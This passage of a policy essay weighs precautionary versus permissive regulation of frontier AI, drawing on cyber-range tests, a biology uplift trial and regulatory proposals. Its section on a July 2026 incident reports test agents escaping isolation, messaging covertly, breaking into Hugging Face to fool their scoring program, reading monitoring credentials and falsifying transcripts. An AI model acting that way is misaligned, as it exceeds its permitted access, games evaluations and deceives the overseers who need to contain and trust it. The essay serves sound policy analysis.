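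Defenders of precaution therefore have to describe a realistic way in which the technology could cause a catastrophe, not just show that the worst case is terrible. They must also explain why the proposed restriction would make catastrophe less likely overall, after allowing for rivals who ignore it and for disasters that AI might have prevented, and why the reduction in risk is worth the benefits people would lose. They needn't give exact probabilities, but their case should hold across the plausible range. Opponents who argue that AI might prevent a pandemic should likewise have to explain what the model would contribute and why it would come too late if the developer waited.

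## Whether frontier AI falls under the exception

Thierer's exception depends on whether a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or a direct threat to life. People who think frontier AI falls under it usually fear attacks on computer networks, biological weapons, or AI systems that act outside their developers' control. By December 2026 there was much more evidence about network attacks and loss of control than a year earlier, but still little about biological weapons.

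### Attacks on networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated company networks and has models attack them. A full attack on one of these networks, called The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

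These results are relevant to the developer with the inconclusive test, whose model also completed most of the steps but not the last ones. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept getting further as it used more computing power, up to the limit the testers had set. If the developer's model behaves similarly, its failure to finish is weak evidence that it would fail with more time.

The Last Ones had no active defenders, so AISI spent five months preparing a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. On 1 December it announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

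AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result applies to a criminal with an unguarded copy. Customers of the ordinary product should find such attacks much harder. The network had automated protection but no security staff, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. Both can be right, since models may be capable of more than they did in a test and still pose less danger to a hospital with a good security team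 than the test suggests.

OpenAI had already reached a similar view of GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out "critical" abilities, the level at which its rules require stronger safeguards during development and before release. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model had reached that level. The company believed that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a testing firm that worked with OpenAI, supports that conclusion. It reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

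According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released the model broadly, with stronger protections, two days after the designation. OpenAI had set the threshold itself, judged that its model had crossed it, and decided which protections were good enough.

Meanwhile, criminals were using much cheaper models. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), since at least August attackers had been using ARTEX, a free program that directs AI models to break into networks. They stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, and gained access to more than 2,250 customer systems by attacking one backup service. The developer said ARTEX was for authorised security testing and withdrew it in October, but copies continued to circulate.

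### A trial in biology

The best experiment on AI and biological weapons tested models that were already old when its results appeared. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that together resembled making a virus. They randomly chose who could use AI models and who had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, and the difference was not significant.

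This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists, but weaker evidence that they gave no help. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though chance could explain each difference. The pooled results suggest that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from somewhat reducing the chance of success to more than doubling it. So few people finished the whole sequence that a trial of this size would probably have missed a doubling of their chances.

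The trial also can't show what a trained biologist could do with AI, or what anyone could do with a later model. In Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra always did, so one generation's failure doesn't mean the next will fail too. Progress in biology may be slower because a model can't do the hands-on lab work for a beginner, but that is a guess until someone repeats the experiment.

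### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested whether several of its models, including one it never intended to release, could exploit software flaws. Each agent (a copy of a model working on a task) was supposed to work alone and without internet access. But about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

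Many of the agents had impossible tasks. Their messages suggest that they broke in mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so they could fool it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the program didn't perform the check they were trying to get around, and the intrusion didn't raise their scores.

Detection and disclosure took about eight weeks:

- Late May: a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
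- 27 June: a monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff on call decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
- 11 to 13 July: agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, without knowing whose.
- 19 to 21 July: another alert led OpenAI to investigate, connect its agents to the attack and say so publicly.

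The damage was limited. Axios reports that the agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no tampering with its public models and data.

Advocates of resilience can point to much of this as support for their view. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days, partly with its own AI tools, and closed the security holes. OpenAI traced the cause, isolated the model responsible, delayed some of its training and published its findings. It also found that its agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in such tests when it used the instructions and controls of its ordinary product. On this reading, OpenAI left out precautions it already had and can now restore them.

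Restrictions on AI hindered the response to the attack. When Hugging Face tried to use leading commercial models to analyse it, their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Its staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, on their own computers. The episode illustrates Wildavsky's point that rules meant to prevent danger can hamper people who are coping with it.

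But noticing the error and tracing its cause were both less certain than the outcome suggests. OpenAI missed two warnings. Axios reports that its agents later broke into OpenAI's own systems too, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the monitoring tool meant to catch intruders. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. The three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their report, though they said they had noted anything important it removed.

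The damage also stayed small partly because the agents were trying to get a better score, and some refused to take part or tried to stop the transfer of private data. Nobody at OpenAI had arranged this. Agents with the same access that were trying to destroy data, or working for someone who was, might have done much more harm before anyone stopped them.

Other organisations besides OpenAI have lost control of their tests. Axios says that Anthropic and Meta reported intrusions into real systems during their own testing, and AISI disclosed that its agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. None of these incidents became a disaster, but four incidents are too few to show that people can reliably contain them. If people could contain only 60 percent of such incidents, they would still have about a 13 percent chance of containing four in a row. Lessons from these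 incidents also don't seem to have carried over automatically to the next model. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

The July incident therefore supports relying on resilience against intrusions of about this size, if developers have already installed monitoring. It is much weaker evidence about intrusions that destroy something before monitoring detects them.

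### The words applied

| Condition | Attacks on networks | Biological weapons | Loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highly probable | Ordinary attacks are; nobody knows about a catastrophic one | Unknown | Intrusions during tests are; nobody knows about a catastrophe |
| Tangible | Yes | Yes, if it happened | Yes |
| Immediate | Yes, for ordinary attacks | Not shown | Yes, for intrusions |
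| Irreversible | Stolen data stays stolen | Deaths would be | Mostly repaired so far |
| Catastrophic | Possible but not shown | Possible but not shown | Possible but not shown |
| Threatening to life | Yes, if it stops a hospital's work | Yes | Not so far |

Frontier AI has some probable harms and some potentially catastrophic ones, but nobody has shown that any one harm is both. If meeting a single condition is enough, frontier AI falls under the exception, but so do cars and ladders. If one harm must meet every condition, frontier AI doesn't fall under it, and the evidence as of 2026 is far from showing otherwise.

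If the conditions are factors to weigh, the result depends on how much a demonstrated ability raises the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose that in any year there is a 20 percent chance that someone gets hold of an unguarded model, a 10 percent chance that this person wants to cause mass harm, and a 25 percent chance that the defences then fail. These three numbers are guesses. With them, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.5 percent if the model is certainly capable of the attack, and 0.05 percent if there is a 10 percent chance that it is capable. A result like the one from Zero Energy can therefore multiply the estimated danger by ten and still leave it small.

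Even a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe would not justify a permanent ban, because it is below the earlier threshold of 1 percent for a catastrophe 99 times as bad as wrongful restriction. It could easily justify a three-week delay, but Thierer's exception concerns the most extreme controls, and the evidence on today's models is too weak to justify those.

 

Some people who share Thierer's instincts have moved away from permissionless innovation as the default. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball agrees that America did well by leaving computers and the internet alone, but thinks Mythos made it clear that the same approach is unlikely to work for frontier AI. He also rejects a licensing agency, because he can't see how one body could cover so many kinds of risk.

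### Normal technology or rapid self-improvement

How people read this evidence depends largely on what they expect next. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because organisations had to reorganise their work before they could benefit. They expect powerful AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give society time to adapt. They think people can keep control of AI by familiar means, such as monitoring it and limiting its access, and they prefer resilience to restricting who may have the technology. In a guide published that September, they stressed that "normal" didn't mean mundane or predictable.

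The Hugging Face incident fits their view fairly well, since OpenAI's tests lacked both monitoring and limits on access. The attacks with ARTEX fit it less well. The program came out in July, criminals were using it by August, and by early November researchers had found over 1,600 copies exposed on the internet, according to the FBI. Hospitals often have to retrain staff or satisfy a regulator before adopting a new tool, and criminals don't, so slow adoption by careful organisations may be part of the danger.

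*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025) describes a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and improve each other until they far surpass people, all within about a year. If something like this happened, developers might not have time to learn from a mistake before a more capable system arrived, so it might be too late to deal with problems after they appeared.

Winter and Bullock say an early form of this is under way, since engineers at some leading companies report that AI writes most of the code for the next generation of models. That doesn't guarantee a runaway process. If coding takes up half of a research project and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast, because the other half still takes as long as before. The project speeds up dramatically only if AI also chooses the experiments, runs them and judges the results.

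In a joint November 2025 essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the two camps agreed that AI would no longer be a normal technology if systems that could match people at nearly everything arrived soon. So they disagree mainly about a forecast, and whether someone who accepts Thierer's exception applies it to AI could depend on which forecast they believe. Winter and Bullock similarly say that support for leaving AI to the market usually depends, at least tacitly, on doubts about how capable it will become.

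### Acting on thin evidence

The International AI Safety Report (2026), written by over 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the resulting difficulty an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench ineffective rules if they act early, or leave society exposed to harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

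Participants in the biology trial did their laboratory work in the summer of 2025, and the results came out the following February, when newer models were already on sale. If a government had banned the tested models in 2025 for fear that novices would use them to make viruses, it would have acted on a danger the trial didn't find. But a government that relies on the trial in December 2026 is relying on results for models that have since been replaced.

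For cyberattacks, the pace of progress is itself a reason for concern. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold a year. Its estimate the previous November had been eight months, and the next two models beat both trends. AISI cautions that its tests contain few long tasks and that the trend is not a forecast. But even at the slower rate, by the time a year-long study was finished, the models on sale would be able to complete tasks nearly three times as long as the models it had studied could.

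Winter and Bullock argue that hiring experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that waits until the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late. This is a strong argument for starting early to build the ability to judge models, but it doesn't establish how strict the judgment should be.

### If rivals carry on

Even if frontier AI falls under the exception, restraint in one country may achieve little when developers elsewhere carry on. The attacks with ARTEX support this objection, because holding back a new American model would not have stopped them. ARTEX works with American models too, but the FBI says attackers mostly used Chinese ones, especially cheap models from DeepSeek.

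Rivals are also not far behind. Epoch AI, an AI research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. Most leading Chinese models are open, so this gap also roughly indicates how far open models trail closed ones. For cyberattacks, AISI found in 2026 that recent open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It warned that this finding did not predict whether open models would soon match the more recent jumps in closed models' abilities. An Economist editorial republished by Mint concluded that American restrictions could gain "months, or a year at most", and that a permanent block was unworkable.

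A few months can still be useful if defenders get the model first, because attackers who later get a capable open model can't exploit flaws that have already been fixed. Anthropic let companies such as Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase use Mythos to find and fix flaws in important software while it withheld the model from the public. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a limited time to strengthen protections before such abilities become widely available. This argument doesn't depend on the motives of the companies making it, which also sell the tools for defence.

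The three-week delay shortens the lead slightly, by about a sixth if the lead is four months and a tenth if it is seven. It may not shorten the lead at all if rivals learn partly by training on the outputs of released models, since they would have to wait too. A delay longer than the lead is much harder to defend, because ordinary companies would lack the best tools while foreign attackers had equally good ones.

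The objection is even weaker for accidents during testing. If OpenAI isolates its agents properly, Hugging Face is safer from those agents whatever developers in China do, though a careless rival would still be a separate danger.

How much a delay helps against deliberate attacks depends on how quickly defenders use it. A hospital that takes six months to install a security update will gain little from a three-week head start. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh advised organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days, and admitted that his advice was otherwise not new.

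## Rules between the two defaults

Many writers on AI law reject the choice between the two defaults. In *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, Herbosch (2026) compares the EU's AI Act with an American proposal to suspend state AI laws for ten years, and argues that each would partly defeat its own aims. He would instead add a few narrow duties to existing law, such as keeping thorough records and making clear who is accountable. He expects these duties to greatly improve safety with little harm to innovation. According to the Emotional AI Lab, Rosner and Bakir also call the choice false. They note that the EU's draft AI Act would have banned some systems while leaving others to voluntary codes and transparency duties, which are compatible with permissionless innovation.

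In his study for the R Street Institute, Thierer says that policymakers must choose between permissionless innovation and the precautionary principle. In his Technology Liberation Front essay, he concedes that many hybrids exist, but he thinks the crucial question is which of the two the law starts closer to. He is right that some rule has to apply while a test result is inconclusive, but lawmakers can still choose each of the law's settings separately. The weak forms of the two principles are also compatible, as Kaivanto argued in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*.

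Proposals between the two defaults differ mainly in whether they change who may start, who must produce evidence, what standard developers must meet, or what happens if evidence is missing or someone gets hurt.

### Capacity before rules

Winter and Bullock would let developers release models much as they do now, while governments learn enough to regulate well if they ever need to. They call this strategy radical optionality and make four assumptions:

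- There is a real possibility that, within ten years, developers will build AI that transforms society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to govern them.
- A technology with such large military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Building the institutions for that oversight takes years.

Someone could accept all four and still want licensing immediately. Winter and Bullock prefer to wait because governments have a poor record of predicting technology. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home taping, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost at once. In 2024 California's legislature passed an AI safety bill that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, and months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model based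 on a final training run that apparently cost less than $6 million.

They therefore want an agency to define terms such as "frontier model", because it can revise a definition faster than a legislature can. But it might not do so. Thierer cites a 2017 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte that found 68 percent of federal regulations had never changed since their adoption, even though agencies can often update such rules without a new law.

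For now, Winter and Bullock want governments to hire experts, test models, protect whistleblowers and collect information from developers. They accept that some safety measures hold back innovation, so they choose measures whose main cost is taxpayers' money. They would spend almost without limit, because they argue that even a 5 percent chance of helping could justify a measure when so much is at stake. That reasoning would permit a lot of waste, and it doesn't help governments choose between two measures that need the same scarce experts.

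The main danger is that governments will act too late. A reader of Bullock's July summary of the essay (Bullock 2026) commented that the harder problem is deciding when to use the option. Congress enacted only 27 bills in 2023, by Winter and Bullock's count, so officials who need a new statute after they recognise a danger could easily wait a year. In that time, at the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of tasks models can complete would grow nearly sixfold. An agency with good staff could repeat the developer's inconclusive test and find that the model can break into the network, but without legal authority it could only ask the developer not to release the model.

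Giving the agency that authority in advance raises the opposite worry, that officials will look for reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock reply that hiring experts and collecting reports give officials little power to abuse. They left wider emergency powers off their list, partly because the Department of War appeared to be using such powers to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. Omitting them makes the proposal safer against bad officials but less useful in an emergency. Lawmakers could partly solve this by writing rules now that take effect only when a specified condition is met, an option Winter and Bullock mention briefly.

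### Safeguards with a trigger

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) explains how, under such rules, developers could start without permission but know in advance what will make them stop. If a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and it delays the model if it needs time to install them.

Karnofsky's main example is a rule for a model that could give someone a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer could release the model only in ways that reliably prevented determined users from getting that advice, and it must keep terrorists from stealing the weights. If it could not do this, it should not even store the model. People who disagree about the danger can agree on this rule. Those who expect the capability next year expect the safeguards then too,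 and those who doubt that it will ever arrive expect developers to pay for little more than the tests.

The tests are the weak point, because nobody can allow the ideal experiment, in which novices would try to build a real weapon with and without the model. Researchers can substitute harmless tasks, as in the trial with 153 novices, but that takes months. Most tests therefore use an easier task than the one people fear. A model that fails is probably safe, but passing doesn't show that it is dangerous. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, making the safeguards compulsory when a model seems close to the threshold. The developer with the inconclusive test would then probably have to add protections against break-ins before release, because its model completed most of the steps.

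Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. The policy led the company to activate stronger safeguards in May 2025, including filters that block requests about chemical and biological weapons. But on 24 February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause if it could not keep the risks acceptable.

Anthropic (2026) says that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. More powerful models were available before longer studies finished. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade rivals and governments to act, but ambiguous results made a weak case for action. It also thought that a company might be unable to provide some of the later safeguards alone.

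Williams and Freund report another reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

The pledge was never as firm as many people thought. From its second version, the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. Karnofsky adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company could always revise the policy. Even so, Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Williams and Freund fear that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but on balance prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not have kept.

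Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still commits the company to delay in two situations: when it has an extremely capable model and no competitor will soon have one, and when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. In other cases, such as a close race with a careless rival, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. A pause in such a race would hurt the company most, though it might also do the least good.

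This history is strong evidence against triggers that a company sets, judges and can revise by itself. It is weaker evidence against triggers in law, which could also bind the company's domestic rivals and let someone else judge the results. But a law wouldn't make the tests clearer, so legislators would still have to decide whether an ambiguous result activates the safeguards. Enforcement may also fail. A comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* cites Karnofsky's own 2024 warning that even regulation could be too hard to enforce across the board.

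### Duties to produce evidence

Legislators can also leave developers free to release their models but require them to produce evidence. Winter and Bullock distinguish transparency, which means publishing information, from reporting, which means giving it to an agency. Publication lets academics and journalists check a developer's claims, while confidential reports can include trade secrets and details that would help attackers. The Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required companies to report the results of safety tests and the security of model weights. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would have had to send an email every few months. The companies accepted the basic idea, but the government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it.

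Such a rule would reveal the inconclusive test. Whistleblower protection would help if the developer left the result out of its report. Many existing laws protect only employees who report a violation, and Winter and Bullock think suddenly releasing a model with the hacking skills of Mythos would probably have been legal. An employee who warned officials about such a release could therefore be fired and have no legal remedy.

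In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), the Stanford computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should rest on a scientific understanding of AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. They want more transparency and better monitoring of harm after release. They also want people to work out in advance which findings would justify which policies.

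Marginal risk is a sensible measure, and it is why the biology trial had a group with only the internet. But the result depends on the baseline. Suppose each new model makes attackers 10 percent more likely to succeed than the one before. Officials who compare each model only with its predecessor may approve ten in a row, although attackers are then about 2.6 times as likely to succeed as at the start. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, avoids this problem.

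Casper and colleagues criticise the demand for a high standard of proof before regulation. They warn that calls for evidence can become a reason for delay, as tobacco companies used them for decades. The two groups agree more than their papers' titles suggest, since both want governments to collect evidence actively. They differ mainly on how much to do before that evidence arrives. A plan that sets a response to every finding also needs one for when nobody finds anything. To discourage delay, for example, a law could require the developer to repeat its test within three weeks and let an agency limit the release if the developer misses the deadline.

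A duty to report bad results can also discourage developers from looking for them. If only one of two developers runs a difficult test, only that one risks having a bad result to report. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by specifying which tests all developers must run, though developers may then train their models to pass those tests. Letting outside inspectors choose some of the tests would make that harder.

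### Paying for harm

A duty of care requires developers to take reasonable precautions but leaves the choice of precautions largely to them. Anyone harmed by a developer's failure to meet this duty can sue for negligence. Under strict liability, a developer must pay for harm its system causes even if the developer was careful. Both approaches let developers release systems without permission and rely on the threat of liability to make them cautious.

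Courts can handle some harms of this kind. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, Google and the chatbot company Character.ai agreed in January 2026 to settle a suit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had used the chatbot heavily before he died by suicide. No payment could make up for his death, but she knew which company to sue, and it could afford to pay damages.

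The incentive fails when the damage exceeds a company's assets. Suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets and its model has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of damage. A safeguard costing $300 million would cut that chance to 0.5 percent and the expected damage by $500 million, so society would gain from it. But the developer can't pay more than $10 billion, so the safeguard would reduce its expected liability by only $50 million. A developer that cared only about money would not adopt it.

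A safeguard that costs *c* and lowers the chance of harm by *d* is worth having if *dH* > *c*, where *H* is the damage. A company with assets *A* smaller than *H* gains from the safeguard only if *dA* > *c*. In the example, the company would need assets of over $60 billion. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Raising the damages award doesn't help, because the company still can't pay it.

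Compulsory insurance could give the developer a financial reason to add the safeguard. With full cover at a fair price, the developer would pay a premium of $1 billion without the safeguard and $500 million with it, a saving greater than the cost of the safeguard. This works only if the insurer can check that the safeguard exists and estimate how much it helps. If every developer paid the same premium, insurance would compensate victims but would not improve safety.

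Lawmakers could also require a bond, which is money that the developer sets aside and loses if its model does harm. A developer can't fund a bond larger than its own assets, so a self-funded bond doesn't solve the problem in the example. But it stops the developer from paying the money out to shareholders before victims can claim it. If a bank or insurer guarantees a larger bond, it will want to check the risk, and the arrangement becomes much like insurance.

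Insurers might refuse to cover $100 billion, or have no records to base a price on. American nuclear operators faced a similar difficulty, and a 1957 law led to a shared arrangement. Each site now has about $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident cost more than that, all operators would have to contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. This gives every operator a reason to worry about careless ones. But the law also limits liability to about that total, so operators would not have to pay for damage above it, and the Fukushima accident did far more damage than that.

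The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed making developers pay for part of this risk before a catastrophe occurs. Courts would add punitive damages when a developer causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a disaster. Suppose there is one trillion-dollar catastrophe for every 1,000 accidents that do $100 million of damage each. A court could add $1 billion to the damages for each accident, which a developer with $10 billion could pay. Over 1,000 accidents, the added damages would total $1 trillion, the cost of the catastrophe. Weil combines punitive damages with insurance requirements and strict liability for certain harms, and Bullock lists this combination among the ideas that fit well with radical optionality.

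The ratio of 1 to 1,000 is invented, and a real court would also have to guess it. The method fails if the first serious accident is the catastrophe, or if victims can't find out whose model an attacker used. Liability with insurance works well for large but insurable losses, but the worst cases also require rules that apply before release.

### Staged release and outside inspectors

A staged release limits who may use a model at first, as when Anthropic initially gave Mythos to selected companies. The Economist editorial republished by Mint calls early access for trusted institutions and a period of evaluation "a good start" that governments should formalise. The hospital that fears a break-in would benefit if its security team or software maker received the developer's model three weeks before everyone else.

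In a regulatory sandbox, an agency relaxes some rules for a supervised trial. A hospital might test an AI model that recommends insulin doses on 200 patients, with a nurse checking every dose. A sandbox suits an application like this because everyone knows what counts as a mistake. It is less suitable for the developer's model itself, since small trials rarely reveal misuse.

The editorial also warns that holding models back for long would give great power to the few institutions with access, and that the eventual release would bring a sudden jump that society had no time to adapt to. If a developer finishes a new model every four months, a three-week head start never leaves the public a full generation behind, but a year's head start leaves it three behind. A firm deadline for general release would limit the gap. Officials could also choose their friends as the trusted institutions, and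 applying Hayek's condition for licences to early access would reduce that risk.

Ball proposes private inspectors as an alternative to licensing, nationalisation and laissez-faire. He fears that both the AI industry and its opponents would put political pressure on a licensing agency. He thinks nationalisation would drive away talent, since as much as half of the research staff at leading developers are foreigners. He would start with a national transparency standard and government tests for risks to national security. Private organisations such as METR would then check, much as auditors do, whether the biggest developers' claims about safeguards are true.

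This mainly changes the standard of proof, because someone with access to the model would have to verify a developer's claims. An inspector could tell whether the developer with the inconclusive test had given its model enough time and suitable tools. But Ball's inspectors would only verify claims. A developer can truthfully report a weak safeguard, and somebody else would still have to decide whether it is good enough.

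Inspectors may also go easy on the companies that pay them. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that chose and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when they were actually above it. The researchers assigned other auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely to pass a reading that broke the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. AI developers could pay into a common fund, with an agency assigning the inspectors, though few inspectors are qualified for now.

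Private inspection still depends on a competent government. Ball and others have proposed systems of private regulators, but Winter and Bullock point out that in the best-known of these proposals, a public office must decide which regulators to trust. A voluntary system also has no power over a developer that refuses to take part.

### Faster defences

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to speed up technologies that protect people. In 2023 he named this approach "d/acc", where the *d* stands for "defensive", among other things. His examples include better air filtration and vaccines against pandemics, and software that engineers can mathematically prove to be free of certain flaws. The approach tries to reduce the harm from releasing a technology that should have been held back, without changing whether developers need permission or who bears the burden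 of proof.

Better defences could make a catastrophe much less likely. The earlier guesses put the annual chance of a capable model leading to a catastrophe at 0.5 percent, assuming a 25 percent chance that defences fail during an attack. If better defences cut that chance of failure to 5 percent, the annual chance of catastrophe would fall to 0.1 percent. Like other forms of resilience, better defences would also help whichever model an attacker used.

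But the same tools can help attackers, so faster research doesn't always favour the defender. Many hospitals also lack the money and staff to install fixes quickly. Companies underinvest in some defences because most of the benefit goes to other people, as with a vaccine that protects those who never took it. Public money for installing defences would help with both problems, but not in time for an attack next month.

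In January 2025 Buterin supported liability rules as well as defence. In case those rules proved too weak, he suggested having the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical time. That would be a far more drastic restraint than anything Winter and Bullock propose.

Governments could combine several of these rules, and Bullock sees liability and private inspection as useful parts of radical optionality. Each rule on its own would apply to the developer with the inconclusive test roughly as follows.

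| Rule | What it changes | What happens to the model | What could go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity first | How well the government can judge the evidence | The developer may release it while an agency repeats the test | The agency finds a danger but has no power to act |
| Conditional safeguards | Who may start, once a model nears a threshold | Release waits until protections against break-ins are in place | The developer denies that the model is near the threshold |
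| Duties to produce evidence | Who must produce evidence | The developer reports the result and repeats the test, but may release the model meanwhile | The second result arrives after the damage |
| Liability with insurance | The standard of care and the consequence of harm | The developer may release it if an insurer will cover it, probably after a second test | The damage exceeds the cover, or nobody can trace the attack to the model |
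| Staged release and inspection | Who may start first, and who checks the evidence | Vetted defenders get it for three weeks while inspectors examine the test, then everyone gets it | Defenders don't fix their systems in time |
| Defensive acceleration | The consequence of a wrongful release | The developer may release it while hospitals get help to update their software and back up their records | Attackers benefit from the model before the hospitals finish |

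## Which default governments apply to AI

In late 2026, a developer can release a frontier model in the European Union without anyone's approval, despite the EU's reputation for precaution. In the United States, which has a reputation for permissionless innovation, officials have forced one frontier model off the market by letter and limited the release of another. Politicians' descriptions of their rules are a poor guide to who may start, who must produce evidence, how strong that evidence must be, and what happens if nobody produces it.

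### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies different rules to different kinds of AI. It bans a few practices outright. Most duties for high-risk systems, which are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, apply before sale. The maker must manage the risks, test the system, document how it works and declare that it complies. After sale, it must monitor the system and report serious incidents. The maker bears the burden of proof, but in most areas it also judges whether it has met that burden, without needing an official's approval.

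An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties until December 2027 for areas such as hiring and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Until then, a company can sell the hiring tool that marks down older applicants without first completing these checks, although discrimination law still applies. The Act also generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on sale when the duties begin, unless their makers significantly change the design. Employers could therefore start depending on a faulty tool in 2027 and keep it, which is the kind of entrenchment Collingridge worried about.

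Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models have had to document how they trained and tested each model, give information to businesses that build on it and publish a summary of the training data. If a model has systemic risk, the company must also evaluate it, reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the company must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The company may argue that its model is an exception, but the heavier duties still apply if it can't substantiate the argument.

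None of this requires approval before release. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to write a safety report before releasing a model, and to release it only if they judge, by their own criteria, that the risks are acceptable with a safety margin. The developer with the inconclusive test would have to explain why a model that completed most steps of a break-in was still within that margin. If it concluded that the risks were acceptable, it could release the model the same week.

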